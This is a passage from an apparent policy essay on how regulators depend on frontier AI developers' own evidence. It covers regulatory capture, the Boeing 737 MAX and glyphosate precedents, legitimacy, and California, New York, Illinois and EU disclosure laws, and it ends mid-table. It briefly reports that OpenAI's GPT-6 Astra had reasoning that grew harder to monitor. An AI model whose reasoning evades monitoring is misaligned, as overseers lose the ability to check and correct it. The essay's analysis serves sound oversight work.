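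METR was not fully independent either. It had signed a confidentiality agreement, and Anthropic could veto publication of the whole review. Anthropic removed nothing and did not use the veto. METR wants future agreements to restrict the company to redacting sensitive details.

The veto was less dangerous than it sounds because Anthropic allowed METR to say publicly, throughout the process, that it was reviewing the report. If the review had not appeared, outsiders would have known it was missing and could have drawn their own conclusions. Unravelling depends on that knowledge, which outsiders lack in Dye's account. By contrast, companies could withdraw unnoticed from METR's assessment of four developers, but METR did state that, except where the report noted otherwise, the companies had removed nothing important to its conclusions. Such a statement makes gaps much easier for readers to interpret.

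Developers still choose whether to have outside review. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the company's August 2026 report, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) notes that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which the company set up to hold it to its public mission, can request an external review of the report but had not done so. Anthropic has also exposed its arguments to more outside criticism than most of its rivals, and an official who compared developers only by the criticism published about them would penalise it for that.

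### Does reputation keep developers honest?

A frontier developer does have reasons to report honestly. It deals with the same officials year after year, and it knows that critics can hold its published reports against it, as Charnock and colleagues point out.

*Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (Kartik, 2009) models the case between cheap talk and verifiable disclosure, where a sender can lie but faces some penalty for it. Senders still shade their reports. A receiver who understands their incentives can correct for this over part of the scale, because senders with worse news still give worse reports. The correction fails at the favourable end, where senders with quite different risks all give the best report available. For developers, that would be a phrase like "very low risk". Anthropic's conclusion about automated research could be entirely sincere, and an official would still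 learn little from the phrase about how low the risk is.

Reputation also depends on whose opinion matters to the company. Gujarat's auditors were chosen and paid by the plants they audited, so a reputation for strictness would have lost them business. German banks dealt with the same supervisors for years and still gave them low estimates of risk. Developers answer to customers and investors as well as to regulators, and nobody has shown that a late system card cost Google or xAI any sales.

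Concern for reputation can even make reports less complete. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that a developer that reveals how much freedom it gives its internal models may attract criticism or regulatory attention. They argue that the company benefits from finding worrying uses early, which is true, but it can find them without telling anyone. Fear of embarrassment discourages false statements that someone might expose, but it encourages silence about everything else. This roughly matches the record so far, in which outright lies are hard to find but omissions, delays and generous interpretations are common.

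Anthropic's survey about Opus 4.6 shows what a critic can and can't learn from the public record. The risk report stated that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. The model's earlier system card showed that five of them had first answered otherwise, which was enough to raise a doubt. But one of the five had never directly answered the question, even after the follow-up, and Anthropic had counted that person as a no. METR learned this only because Anthropic told it in private correspondence, and METR then expected the company to correct the report.

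## How do developers' staff and definitions shape what regulators think?

An official can come to think much as a developer does even if she discounts everything in its reports. The experts she consults may have worked for the developer, and the categories she uses to judge a model may come from a company document. Scholars of regulation have described several ways this can happen without bribery or bad faith.

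### Capture without bribery

Wagner (2010), in *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture*, explained how sheer volume can give a company control. She was writing about US agencies that make detailed technical rules, especially on pollution. The process runs roughly like this:

1. The law makes the agency consider everything that participants send in, and sets no limit on length or relevance.
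2. Companies with money and technical staff submit comments, memoranda and petitions, and ask for meetings, throughout the life of a rule.
3. Groups with less money can't keep up with the material and drop out.
4. Nobody remains to point out what is irrelevant or one-sided, so the rule drifts towards the participants who stayed.

Wagner stresses that this can happen to officials who are determined to resist industry, and even when the companies aren't trying to manipulate anyone. A developer could honestly answer a small office's question with 70,000 agent messages, the number METR's investigators faced at OpenAI, and the office might still learn nothing.

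James Kwak, a law professor, described cultural capture in a chapter on the financial crisis for the Tobin Project's *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2013). He argued that officials fall back on social cues when the evidence is too complicated to settle a question. They more readily accept a view from people they see as their own kind, whose status they admire, or whom they know. Suppose an official has to decide whether a developer has adequately explained an odd test result. She studied in the same department as the researcher explaining it, admires his work and will see him at a conference next month. These ties make it a little more awkward for her to say she isn't convinced, and she may not notice their effect.

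*Complexity, capacity, and capture*, a chapter by the political scientist Nolan McCarty in the same book, argued that regulators of a complex industry will tend to favor it even if they are loyal to the public. They need expertise to predict what a rule will do, and that expertise exists mainly inside the companies. Regulators can hire from the companies, ask them, or act in ignorance, and acting in ignorance may be worse for the public than accepting a somewhat lenient rule.

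The cheap-talk model shows how strong this pressure can be. A regulator that listens to a mildly biased developer (b = 0.1) and then decides for itself has a mean squared error of 0.031. If it lets the developer decide instead, the developer always sets the strictness 0.1 below the true risk, and the error falls to 0.1², or 0.01. Delegating beats deciding with no information for any bias below about 0.29. A sensible regulator might therefore delegate, provided it knows how biased the company is and the bias doesn't grow once nobody is watching.

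### The Boeing 737 MAX

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has long delegated in this way. Since 2009 Boeing has had a unit of its own employees who approve parts of its aircraft designs on the FAA's behalf. When Boeing was developing the 737 MAX, the unit had about 1,500 members, and an FAA office with a few dozen staff oversaw them.

Boeing's 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward, which made the nose tend to rise in some conditions. Boeing added software called MCAS to push the nose down automatically. It first designed MCAS for rare high-speed manoeuvres, but in 2016 it extended the software to low speeds and let it move the horizontal tail by up to 2.5 degrees at a time instead of 0.6. MCAS could activate repeatedly based on readings from a single sensor. Two MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019 after faulty readings triggered it,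 killing 346 people.

The Transportation Department's inspector general reported in 2020 that Boeing had presented MCAS to the FAA as a modification of an existing system that would rarely activate. FAA flight-test staff knew about the 2016 change, but key certification engineers and the officials responsible for pilot training did not. The FAA had also agreed to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. An international panel of aviation authorities concluded in 2019 that the FAA had known too little about MCAS to assess independently whether Boeing's proposed checks were adequate.

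People who were supposed to represent the FAA had some of the missing information. The House transportation committee's final report (2020) describes a 2012 simulator test in which a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted MCAS activation and judged the result catastrophic. At least four of Boeing's authorised representatives knew of this, and none told the FAA. In a 2016 internal survey, 39% of the representatives who responded said they had felt undue pressure.

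Ignorance doesn't explain everything the FAA did. The House committee found that FAA managers sometimes overruled their own specialists after Boeing objected, which is closer to what Kwak describes. After the first crash, the FAA estimated that the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal accidents over its lifetime without a software fix, but it let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on one.

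Boeing also admitted, to settle a criminal charge in January 2021, that two of its technical pilots had misled the FAA about MCAS, although a jury later acquitted the only one who stood trial. Unlike the inquiries that blamed delegation, a committee appointed by the transportation secretary concluded in January 2020 that the system was effective and should continue.

Congress kept delegation but changed its terms in December 2020. Manufacturers must now tell the FAA about any system that can move the flight controls without a pilot's command. The FAA approves each member of a company's unit and assigns them advisers from its own staff, and managers who interfere with the unit's work face penalties. The company still pays the unit's members, so the conflict of interest remains. In February 2024, an expert panel required by Congress reported that Boeing's reorganised unit still left room for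 retaliation, for example through salaries.

The Japanese parliament's commission on the Fukushima nuclear accident found in 2012 that the operator, TEPCO, knew so much more than its regulators that their roles had reversed, and that the regulators ended up serving the industry's wish to avoid new safety requirements. AI regulators start from a weaker position than aviation and nuclear regulators, who could draw on decades of public engineering standards.

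### How much of this has happened in AI?

In an early study, *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) asked AI policy experts, mostly in the United States, how industry influenced US policy. They held 17 interview sessions in January and February 2024. Experts named agenda-setting in 15 sessions, advocacy such as lobbying in 13, and information management, which mostly meant withholding facts, in 9. In 7 sessions, they mentioned the status that policymakers give to company executives and engineers.

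One expert, a former congressional staffer, said that companies prefer to argue about technical details, where they have more data and can produce more. The staffer compared this to arguing with the military about its own statistics. Another expert said that executives dismiss outside experts as out of date and claim that people who really build AI aren't worried about it.

The experts gave little support to Wagner's mechanism or to the strongest form of Kwak's. Only one mentioned information overload, and none thought regulators identified with the AI industry as financial regulators had with banks. Most did not believe industry had already captured US policy on general-purpose AI. These are opinions from a small sample, and the interviewers showed the experts a table of possible mechanisms, which may have prompted some answers. The interviews also took place before the US had any rules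 on general-purpose AI in force to capture.

*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) instead studied news coverage around major international AI events. It identified 27 established patterns of corporate capture, according to the University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how 'Big AI' influences AI laws and oversight*. News articles are good evidence that companies try these methods, but weaker evidence that the methods changed a law.

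Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, came closer to testing Wagner's idea. They extracted the sources cited in 2,664 public comments on 40 US government proposals and requests for information about AI. Comments from universities, civil society groups, government bodies and trade associations cited 1.7 to 2.4 times as many sources as business comments of the same length. University comments cited research articles at roughly eight times the business rate. We would expect the reverse if companies were overwhelming officials with technical evidence.

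Tran and colleagues conclude that there is little support for the idea that public comments alone are a means of information capture. That is fair, but their test favors companies more than it appears to. Wagner was worried about volume, and a comparison at equal length ignores differences in how much each group writes. The researchers also removed attached reports, where one would expect much of that volume to be. Comments are also only one channel, and a company that can brief officials privately has less need to persuade them through public comments.

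Private briefing matters more for frontier models because little of their oversight runs through formal rulemaking. In September 2026 a White House official told Curi that AI companies have the most expertise in AI and should agree among themselves on what they want (*Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, 2026). McCarty's argument predicts this kind of deference, but the official may simply prefer light regulation.

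### People who move

The US testing centre's recent leadership history shows how hard it is to find an expert without ties to developers. In the spring of 2026, when the centre was still called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former OpenAI and Anthropic researcher, to run it. Accounts of what happened next differ. MeriTalk's *Trump Administration Taps Chris Fall to Lead CAISI* relays a Washington Post report that officials asked Burns to resign after the White House realised that he had worked for Anthropic. Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, cites unnamed sources who said Burns was still being onboarded when the department picked someone else.

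The replacement was Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science and then worked at MITRE, a non-profit research organisation. He left after three months. A Commerce official told Axios that the appointment had always been temporary, and the head of the centre's parent agency took over as acting director. If the Post's account is right, the government treated experience at a frontier developer as disqualifying, and replaced a man who had worked at two of them with someone experienced in managing other kinds of science. This avoided one conflict of interest but left the centre more dependent on what developers chose to explain.

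Policy researchers also move to developers and regulators. In November 2026 the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, published *Trust but Verify*, a guide by Singer, Ziosi and colleagues to implementing California's frontier AI law. Some contributors have since changed jobs, according to the guide's contributor list. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who helped lead the state report that first outlined the law's approach, is now at Anthropic. Dean Ball, an adviser to the project who had earlier worked on AI policy in the White House, is now at OpenAI. Michael Chen moved to a government agency, California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives incident reports under the law.

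None of this shows that anyone slanted the guide. It recommends stronger evaluation and fuller incident reporting, which developers may not welcome. But readers can't tell when a contributor began to think about their next job, and a possible employer can influence someone without making an offer. If most of the interesting jobs in a field are at three or four companies, a young researcher has some reason not to make enemies there.

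Outside evaluators have similar ties. Curi reports that one of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack is married to Paul Christiano, who recently joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation. Christiano once led alignment research at OpenAI, founded the organisation that METR grew out of, and headed AI safety at the US testing institute. METR says he joined the board after the investigation ended and that it takes no funding from frontier developers. METR's published report criticised OpenAI in places, so the connection does not seem to have softened it much.

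The case for letting developers' staff join regulators is strong. AI companies and safety officials told Curi that the field has always been small and close-knit, and that people from frontier developers are well placed to judge what a model can do. They also have tacit knowledge that no report conveys. A ban on hiring former employees would force regulators to ask the companies more questions and take more of the answers on trust.

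Safeguards can reduce the harm. Disclosure, as in the Carnegie guide, at least lets readers allow for a possible bias. US law already bars federal officials from working on matters that affect their own finances, including shares they hold and companies they are negotiating with for a job. It also bars former officials from representing a company in a specific case they handled in government. The ban on former officials generally doesn't cover broad rules, so someone who helped write a general threshold for dangerous models could leave government and soon argue a developer's side on it.

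Those rules address money and favours more than habits of mind. To counter those habits, Kwak suggested that agencies appoint a devil's advocate to argue against the industry's view. Wei and colleagues recommend building independently funded technical expertise in government and civil society. This is slower than hiring from a developer, but it would give officials other experts to consult.

### Whose thresholds?

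A company's definitions can shape what regulators think even when no one moves from the company into government. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, an early safety framework, in 2023. By early 2024, an expert in the interview study was worried that such announcements "essentially set[] the agenda for regulation". In 2025, California passed a law requiring large developers to publish safety frameworks and follow them. According to *Trust but Verify*, the law lets companies design their own risk practices because they hold much of the relevant expertise, and it gives public bodies ways to check their claims. New York and Illinois have since adopted similar legal frameworks.

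California's legislature defined a catastrophic risk, roughly, as a risk that a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage. But the developer decides which test result would show that a model poses such a risk. The law thus copied the form of the companies' policies and left most of the thresholds to them. If a developer sets its threshold too high, it can comply with its framework without ever having to do anything.

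European rules leave similar gaps. The EU AI Office has had the power to enforce the rules for general-purpose models since August 2026, and in practice it does so largely through a voluntary code of practice. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, argues that the code specifies where developers should disclose something but often lets them decide what is relevant and what justification is adequate, which makes value judgements look like technical ones.

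Her clearest example comes from OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra. The model sometimes refused dangerous tasks in tests of what it could do, and OpenAI counted those refusals as successes. If a model completes 40 of 100 tasks, fails 30 and refuses 30, it scores 70% under OpenAI's rule, 40% when refusals count as failures, and 57% when the tester leaves them out. OpenAI's choice is cautious because it would rather overstate a dangerous ability than miss it. But a developer that made the opposite choice could report a much lower score for the same behaviour, and an official comparing the two scores might not notice that the rules differed.

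In another of her examples, the same card reported that Astra's reasoning had become harder to monitor. OpenAI released the model anyway, relying mainly on its judgement that the model was well aligned. More research might show how much monitoring had deteriorated, but it could not settle how much deterioration is acceptable, which at present is mostly the company's decision.

A good defence of this arrangement is that in 2023 hardly anyone outside the developers had tried to say which abilities should trigger which safeguards. A government that had waited for an independent standard might still have none. Wei and colleagues say that self-regulation can often be beneficial, and that they don't regard all agenda-setting as harmful. Rushing to replace this arrangement also carries a risk. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) warns that lawmakers who hurry to protect the public from new technology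 may expose the public to regulatory capture instead.

The defence justifies starting with the companies' definitions, but not letting the companies control how those definitions are revised. A former congressional staffer in the interview study suggested that large companies may want the law to codify what they already do, because this would require little of them and force competitors to catch up. Once other states have copied a definition and companies have built their compliance work around it, a regulator will find it harder to change.

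As a modest remedy, Martino Lena proposes that the AI Office maintain a public list of the points in a model's life at which its developer must make a value judgement, such as when to stop testing. Developers would state what they decided at each point and why. The Office would not prescribe the answers, but it could compare them across companies and question those whose answers differ sharply from the rest. This seems worth trying and unlikely to take much work, since a first version could draw on documents that are already public.

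To write such a list, someone would still have to know which choices matter. Her examples are all choices that developers or the press had already made public, and the Office would have trouble listing a decision that no outsider has heard of. Comparing companies also works only where they differ. If they all stop testing too early, none will look like an outlier.

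## Is a decision legitimate when the regulated company supplied the evidence?

A decision is legitimate if even the people who disagree with it have good reason to accept it as binding. A regulator that relies on a developer's evidence and definitions can reach the right decision without meeting that standard. Suppose officials let a model go on sale because the developer's tests found it safe, and it turns out to be safe. People exposed to the risk could still complain that nobody acting for them had checked. A decision can also be legitimate but wrong, as when a court follows every rule and convicts an innocent person.

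Political scientists commonly judge legitimacy by who had a say, how the authority made the decision, and how good the results are. They call these input, throughput and output legitimacy.

When a regulator depends on a company for evidence, voters keep much of their input because they still elect the legislature that sets up the regulator. But the company gets a say that no voter has, because it selects the evidence.

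Relying on the company's evidence harms the decision-making process most. People affected by a decision should be able to ask for the reasons, challenge them and get an answer. An official can point to the company's system card, but may be unable to answer a follow-up question without asking the company.

Good results are a weak defence of a decision when the danger is a rare catastrophe. If officials carelessly approve a model with a 1% chance of causing a disaster, their decision will look fine 99 times out of 100.

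### The objection

The case against decisions of this kind runs as follows:

1. People bound by a public decision may demand reasons that they, or agents acting for them, can check.
2. When a regulator decides about a frontier model, its reasons rest on evidence that only the developer can check.
3. Whoever alone can check the evidence in effect controls the decision.
4. So authority over frontier models in effect lies with the developers.

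### Must citizens be able to check?

In *What Deliberative Democracy Means*, Amy Gutmann and Dennis Thompson defend something like the first premise. They argue that people who want to impose their will on fellow citizens must publicly give them reasons they can understand. In their view, if a government's main reason for going to war turns out to be false, this casts doubt on both the war and the government's respect for its citizens.

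Few citizens can check the toxicology behind a limit on pesticides, so most modern government would be illegitimate if legitimacy required them to check the evidence themselves. Anderson (2011) argues in *Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony* that technical policies can still be legitimate if citizens can judge whom to trust. She thinks anyone with a high-school education and a web browser can judge whether a scientist has the relevant expertise, is honest, and responds to other experts' criticism, and can find out whether the trustworthy experts agree. For example, she used Wikipedia to find a survey of climate research papers, which showed that 75% accepted human-caused warming, 25% took no position and none rejected it.

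Thomas Christiano (2012), in *Rational deliberation among experts and citizens*, argues that citizens should choose the aims of policy and how to trade them off, while experts work out the means. In his view, a legislator may legitimately act on an economic theory that has substantial support among economists, even if she can't defend it and doesn't know why they rejected the alternatives.

This works only if the experts' support is a reliable guide, and Christiano names four things that help make it one:

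- **Solidarity:** the experts and the people they advise share aims.
- **Overlapping understanding:** an economist can explain a theory to a policy analyst, who can explain most of it to a politician, who can explain some of it to voters.
- **Competition:** experts attached to rival parties and interest groups look for each other's mistakes.
- **Sanctions:** experts who get things badly wrong lose their reputation or their access to politicians.

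The first premise therefore holds in a weaker form. Citizens need good reason to trust someone who can check the evidence, but they don't have to be able to check it themselves.

### Who besides the developer can check?

A frontier developer gets mixed results on Anderson's tests. Its staff are experts, but the company has a financial stake in what people believe, which she counts against a source's honesty. She also distrusts anyone who refuses to share data without good reason, describes their methods too vaguely for others to repeat the work, or announces results to the press before making the case to other experts. Developers often do some of these things, though security is sometimes a good reason for withholding data.

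Anderson's test of consensus is harder to apply. Thousands of climate scientists work on the same questions, and their papers are open to criticism. No such community can form around a company's private tests of an unreleased model. Anderson advises laypeople to suspend judgement until the trustworthy experts agree, but a regulator may have to decide within weeks.

Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asks how a novice could reasonably choose between two experts who disagree. He considers five kinds of evidence: the experts' arguments, the number of other experts on each side, credentials and other appraisals, signs of bias, and track records.

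A novice can learn something from an argument between experts without following all of it. If one expert rebuts every objection and the other never does, that is some evidence that the first knows more. Some parts of a technical dispute, such as METR's complaint about the word "unlikely" in Anthropic's employee survey, may also take no special knowledge to understand.

Goldman is wary of counting experts, because a guru's followers add nothing to what the guru said. Suppose that X makes a claim and Y agrees. The value of Y's agreement depends on this ratio:

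P(Y agrees, given that X makes the claim and it is true) / P(Y agrees, given that X makes the claim and it is false)

An evaluator's agreement with a developer adds no evidence if he is equally likely to agree whether the developer is right or wrong. Suppose an official thinks there is a 50% chance that a model is safe enough, and the developer is four times as likely to vouch for a safe model as for an unsafe one. The developer's assurance should raise her confidence to 80%. An evaluator who has only read the developer's report might agree with it 90% of the time whether or not it is right, so his agreement would leave her at 80%. A tester with his own access to the model might agree 90% of the time when the developer is right and 30% of the time when it is wrong, so his agreement would raise her confidence to about 92%.

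Goldman suggests that experts' track records may be a novice's best evidence for deciding whom to trust. Hardly anyone can predict an eclipse a century ahead, but anyone watching on the day can check the prediction. Some claims about AI models also become easy to check once the public uses the models, but claims about models that never leave the company do not. Because catastrophes are rare, even a careless developer could go years without any of its assurances proving false.

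Guerrero (2016), in *Living with Ignorance*, suggests that novices usually face experts who may all be biased. The situation in frontier AI is similar. Hatheway (2026), in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, writes that most researchers capable of evaluating frontier systems work for the companies that build them, and that nearly 70% of new AI PhDs go straight into the private sector. Academics often need a company's computing power, which affects the questions they ask.

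Officials can only use the research that exists. Pamuk (2022), in *Politics and expertise*, gives the example of early Covid-19 models, which counted deaths over the short term but left out the economic and social effects of lockdowns. People who wanted to criticise lockdowns on those grounds had little research to cite. A frontier developer similarly decides which harms its staff study, and an official may never notice that a study is missing.

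Pamuk proposes giving the public more say over research priorities, awarding some grants by lottery to support unconventional work, and letting democracies withdraw money from some very risky research. All three depend on government funding, which supports most basic science. Frontier developers raise their own money, so a legislature that disliked their research would have to regulate it instead of cutting its funding.

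Her best-known proposal is easier to apply to AI. In Undark's *Zeynep Pamuk on the Case for Creating Science Courts* (2022), she describes a court in which scientists argue for two rival policies and question each other in front of randomly selected citizens, who then choose between the policies. The physicist Arthur Kantrowitz had proposed a science court decades earlier, but he wanted scientists alone to settle the facts before anyone discussed values. Pamuk thinks facts and values can't be separated this way. A court considering whether to release a frontier model could show citizens where the evidence is weak, but only if the sceptical scientists had seen it.

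The second premise is therefore too strong, because outsiders can test released models and a few evaluators see some models before release. It is nearly true for training data, internal models and unpublished company tests, although a legislature could change that by granting access.

### Who decides how much evidence is enough?

Someone has to decide how strong the evidence must be, so evidence alone doesn't settle a decision. The philosopher Heather Douglas has long argued that this choice involves values. A stricter standard keeps more dangerous products off the market but also more harmless ones, so the right standard depends on how bad it would be to allow a dangerous product or block a harmless one.

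Suppose a developer asks 20 novices to attempt a dangerous laboratory task with its model and 20 others to attempt it without the model. Eight succeed with it and four without it. If the model made no difference, a gap at least that large would appear about 30% of the time, so the developer can truthfully report that it found no statistically significant uplift at the usual 5% level. But a trial this small would usually miss a real doubling of the success rate. The model would therefore pass if the regulator required proof of harm, but not if the developer had to rule out a doubling.

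Expertise in AI does not entitle a company to choose between those standards. In Christiano's terms, this is a choice of aims, which belongs to citizens and their representatives. A regulator that depends on a developer for every number can therefore keep considerable authority if it announces beforehand what results it will require, so the third premise is partly wrong.

Even so, the developer keeps some control, because similar choices come up long before the final result. Pathologists who examined the same liver slides from dioxin-fed rats at different times between 1978 and 1990 disagreed about the number of tumours. Douglas argues that values properly affect such judgements, since someone more worried about missing a hazard will count more borderline cases as tumours. An AI tester makes a similar judgement when she decides whether a half-finished answer counts as a success. One score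 may depend on thousands of these judgements, and a regulator that sees only the score can't revise them.

The wording of the evidence also matters. Ivanković (2015), in *Christiano's Deliberative Expertism and Choice Architecture*, objects that Christiano pays too little attention to framing effects, in which different descriptions of the same options lead people to different decisions. "The safeguards blocked 97% of dangerous requests" sounds better than "3 in every 100 dangerous requests got through". Citizens might choose different aims depending on which sentence they read, and at present the developer usually writes it.

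Douglas's *Science, Values, and Citizens* describes science as a continuing process of gathering, contesting and criticising evidence. On this view, a test result that outsiders have had no chance to challenge lacks part of what makes scientific claims worth relying on, even if the company's scientists did excellent work.

### Drugs and aircraft

The strongest reply to the objection is that regulators have relied on applicants' data for decades without losing their legitimacy. Drug companies pay for and run most of the trials that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) considers, and aircraft makers do much of their own testing. If relying on the applicant made a decision illegitimate, most drug approvals would be illegitimate. The drug trials also weaken Hatheway's contrast between AI and medicine, where, she writes, we don't rely on companies to evaluate their own risks.

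Those regulators set conditions for relying on applicants' evidence, some of which they adopted after a scandal. In 1976 FDA investigators discovered serious irregularities at Industrial Bio-Test, then one of the largest American laboratories testing chemicals and drugs for manufacturers. Its staff had invented some results, and three former officials were later convicted of fraud. The FDA responded with rules on how laboratories must run safety studies and keep records, and with inspections to enforce them.

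Access to raw data lets a regulator check the applicant's summary. In 2010 an FDA reviewer reread patient records from a trial of the diabetes drug Avandia and concluded that its maker, GlaxoSmithKline, had handled possible heart problems in ways that favoured the drug. The agency restricted Avandia that year, partly because of other studies, and required an independent re-examination of the trial. Researchers at Duke University largely confirmed the original findings, and the FDA lifted most of the restrictions in 2013. The re-examination gave patients much better reason to accept the company's result, even though the result hardly changed.

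| Condition | Drugs in the United States | Frontier models in autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Prescribed methods | The FDA sets standards for studies and can agree a trial's design in advance | Developers mostly design their own tests |
| Raw data | Applicants hand over records on individual patients | Companies mostly publish summaries; the EU AI Office can demand more |
| Inspection | Officials visit laboratories and trial sites | Outsiders usually visit by invitation |
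| Penalties | The FDA can refuse a drug, and prosecutors can charge people who falsify data | The EU and California can impose fines, but have had little time to use them |
| Rival experts | Public advisory committees, academics and competitors | A small number of evaluators, who mostly need the developer's consent |

Each condition exists in AI only in an early form. Requiring specific test methods would also achieve less than it does for drugs, because a drug trial measures what happens to patients, while nobody has established how well a model's test scores predict what it will do in use.

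The table omits whether a product needs approval before release, which may matter more than any of its rows. A new drug stays off the market until the FDA is satisfied, so a company that supplies weak evidence mostly harms its own prospects. An American AI developer generally needs no approval to release a model, so gaps in the evidence hurt the public first.

Nor are rules on paper enough. Aviation had nearly all of these conditions when the FAA approved the 737 MAX.

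### Glyphosate

Europeans had this argument over glyphosate, the weedkiller in Monsanto's Roundup. Under EU law, a company that wants to sell a pesticide must supply the safety studies. In March 2015 the World Health Organization's cancer agency, which relied on public research, classified glyphosate as probably carcinogenic to humans. That November the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) concluded that it was unlikely to pose a cancer hazard. EFSA had also considered unpublished industry studies that outsiders could not read. But the cancer agency had also looked at commercial weedkillers as well as pure glyphosate, so critics could not tell how much of the disagreement came from the unpublished studies.

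EFSA later gave some of the raw data to members of the European Parliament. Christopher Portier, an American biostatistician, reanalysed the animal studies and reported in 2017 that regulators had overlooked eight significant increases in tumours. EFSA rejected his analysis. Portier was a paid consultant to lawyers suing Monsanto, so a novice using Goldman's test for bias would have had doubts about both sides.

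That same year, journalists found that long passages in the official assessment, drafted by a German government institute, closely matched the manufacturers' application. The institute answered that regulators normally reuse an applicant's text once they have checked it. This may well be true, but a reader can't tell which sentences officials checked and which they merely copied.

More than a million people signed a European citizens' initiative, submitted in October 2017, to ban glyphosate, set EU targets for reducing pesticide use, and base approvals only on published studies that public authorities had commissioned. The European Commission refused the ban and renewed glyphosate's approval for five years. It also refused to have public bodies commission the studies, arguing that companies should pay to prove their products safe, but it promised more openness. In March 2019, an EU court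 annulled the European Food Safety Authority's refusal to release parts of the glyphosate studies.

Regulation 2019/1381, which has applied since March 2021, kept the companies' studies but changed the terms on which regulators may rely on them:

- Companies and laboratories must notify EFSA of the studies they commission, before the work starts. If a study is missing from the later application without good reason, the assessment is delayed.
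- EFSA publishes the studies early in the assessment, apart from details that the law lets companies keep confidential.
- EFSA asks the public whether other relevant data exist.
- Commission experts can visit the laboratories.
- In exceptional cases of serious controversy or conflicting results, the Commission can ask EFSA to commission verification studies, at public expense.

The regulation did not settle the dispute. In 2023 EFSA found no critical areas of concern, the member states failed to reach the required majority for or against renewal, and the Commission renewed the approval for ten years. Opponents could now challenge the studies themselves, whereas earlier critics had often been able to challenge only the secrecy. A decision can be legitimate without the losing side's agreement, but that side must have a fair chance to find mistakes in the evidence.

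Publication alone wouldn't have been enough either. An influential review of glyphosate's safety from 2000 was publicly available for 25 years before the journal retracted it in late 2025, partly over evidence that Monsanto employees had helped write it without credit.

Much of this could carry over to AI. A register of planned tests would work in much the same way. Verification should be quicker, since a cancer study in rats takes about two years, while testers can often repeat a model evaluation in days or weeks if they have the right version of the model and enough detail about the original test. Early publication is the hardest part to copy, because some test material would help attackers and developers could train later models on published questions.

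### Evidence that the public cannot see

If a regulator could see everything the developer sees but had to keep it secret, the second premise of the objection would be false, because an agent of the public could check the evidence. Citizens would then depend on the regulator instead of the company, which is an improvement because a regulator answers to elected politicians and a company answers mainly to its owners. But citizens would still need a way to tell whether the regulator had done its job, and the German institute's copied passages show how hard this is to judge from a finished report.

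A government can keep evidence secret and still publish the standards it uses to judge that evidence. The US government publishes neither for its classified assessment of AI models' hacking ability. Under the same executive order, certain firms can become "trusted partners" with early access to frontier models. The Federation of American Scientists objects that there are no established criteria for this status, so nobody can properly assess whether a firm deserves it. It proposes that the National Institute of Standards and Technology publish some. An attacker would learn very little from these criteria. The government could likewise state in general terms what hacking ability it considers too dangerous, while keeping the test questions secret.

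A regulator could also publish its experts' disagreements. Early in the Covid-19 pandemic, senior American officials unanimously told the public not to wear masks, though scientists were privately debating the evidence. Pamuk told Undark that this show of unanimity made people less willing to believe the officials when the advice changed in April 2020. An agency could report a vote of six to three on a model's safety without revealing dangerous details, and it would then find it easier to change its position. The US testing centre has stopped publishing its research, and outsiders currently can't easily tell whether its staff agree.

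In some British national security cases, a security-cleared lawyer called a special advocate sees secret evidence and challenges it on behalf of the person it concerns, who may not see it. A regulator could similarly appoint a cleared expert to argue against approving a model, in something like a closed session of Pamuk's science court. A known weakness of the arrangement is that special advocates, once they have seen the secret material, generally can't discuss the case with the person they represent without permission, so they may miss an explanation that person could have supplied. A cleared AI expert who couldn't consult outside colleagues would have the same problem, and probably a worse one, because the relevant knowledge is spread across so many specialisms.

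Some evidence also needs to stay secret only for a while. For example, a description of a software flaw that a model discovered is much less dangerous once everyone has repaired the flaw. If regulators had to publish their evidence after a fixed delay, with exceptions for lasting dangers such as instructions for making weapons, outsiders could compare it with the assurances that officials gave at the time. The comparison would come too late to correct the original decision, but it would give citizens a track record to use in judging the regulator's next one.

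## Does requiring disclosure by law close the gap?

Makers of drugs and pesticides must by law hand over their evidence, and California, New York, Illinois and the European Union now similarly require frontier developers to disclose some of what they know. The state laws mostly require developers to publish what the leading ones were already publishing. These laws also penalize false statements, and two of the three protect employees who speak up, but they give officials little power to check anything. The EU's AI Act gives officials much more power, which they have only just started to use.

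### Four laws compared

California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, set the pattern for the other states. The law applies to anyone who uses more than 10^26 computing operations to train a model, including later fine-tuning (*California SB 53 September 2025*, AGORA database of AI laws, 2025). Most of its duties apply only to "large" developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

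New York passed its RAISE Act in 2025 and then rewrote it. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on March 27, 2026. It adopts some of California's key definitions, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Illinois followed with SB 315, which became law on July 6, as Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* reports.

The EU's AI Act covers every provider of a general-purpose model and adds duties for models that pose what it calls systemic risk. A provider can show that it complies by following a Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the EU published in July 2025. Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral among the Code's signatories. Signing is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must still meet the Act's requirements.

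| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) | EU (AI Act and Code of Practice) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; framework and audits from January 2028 | Duties since August 2025, enforcement since August 2026 |
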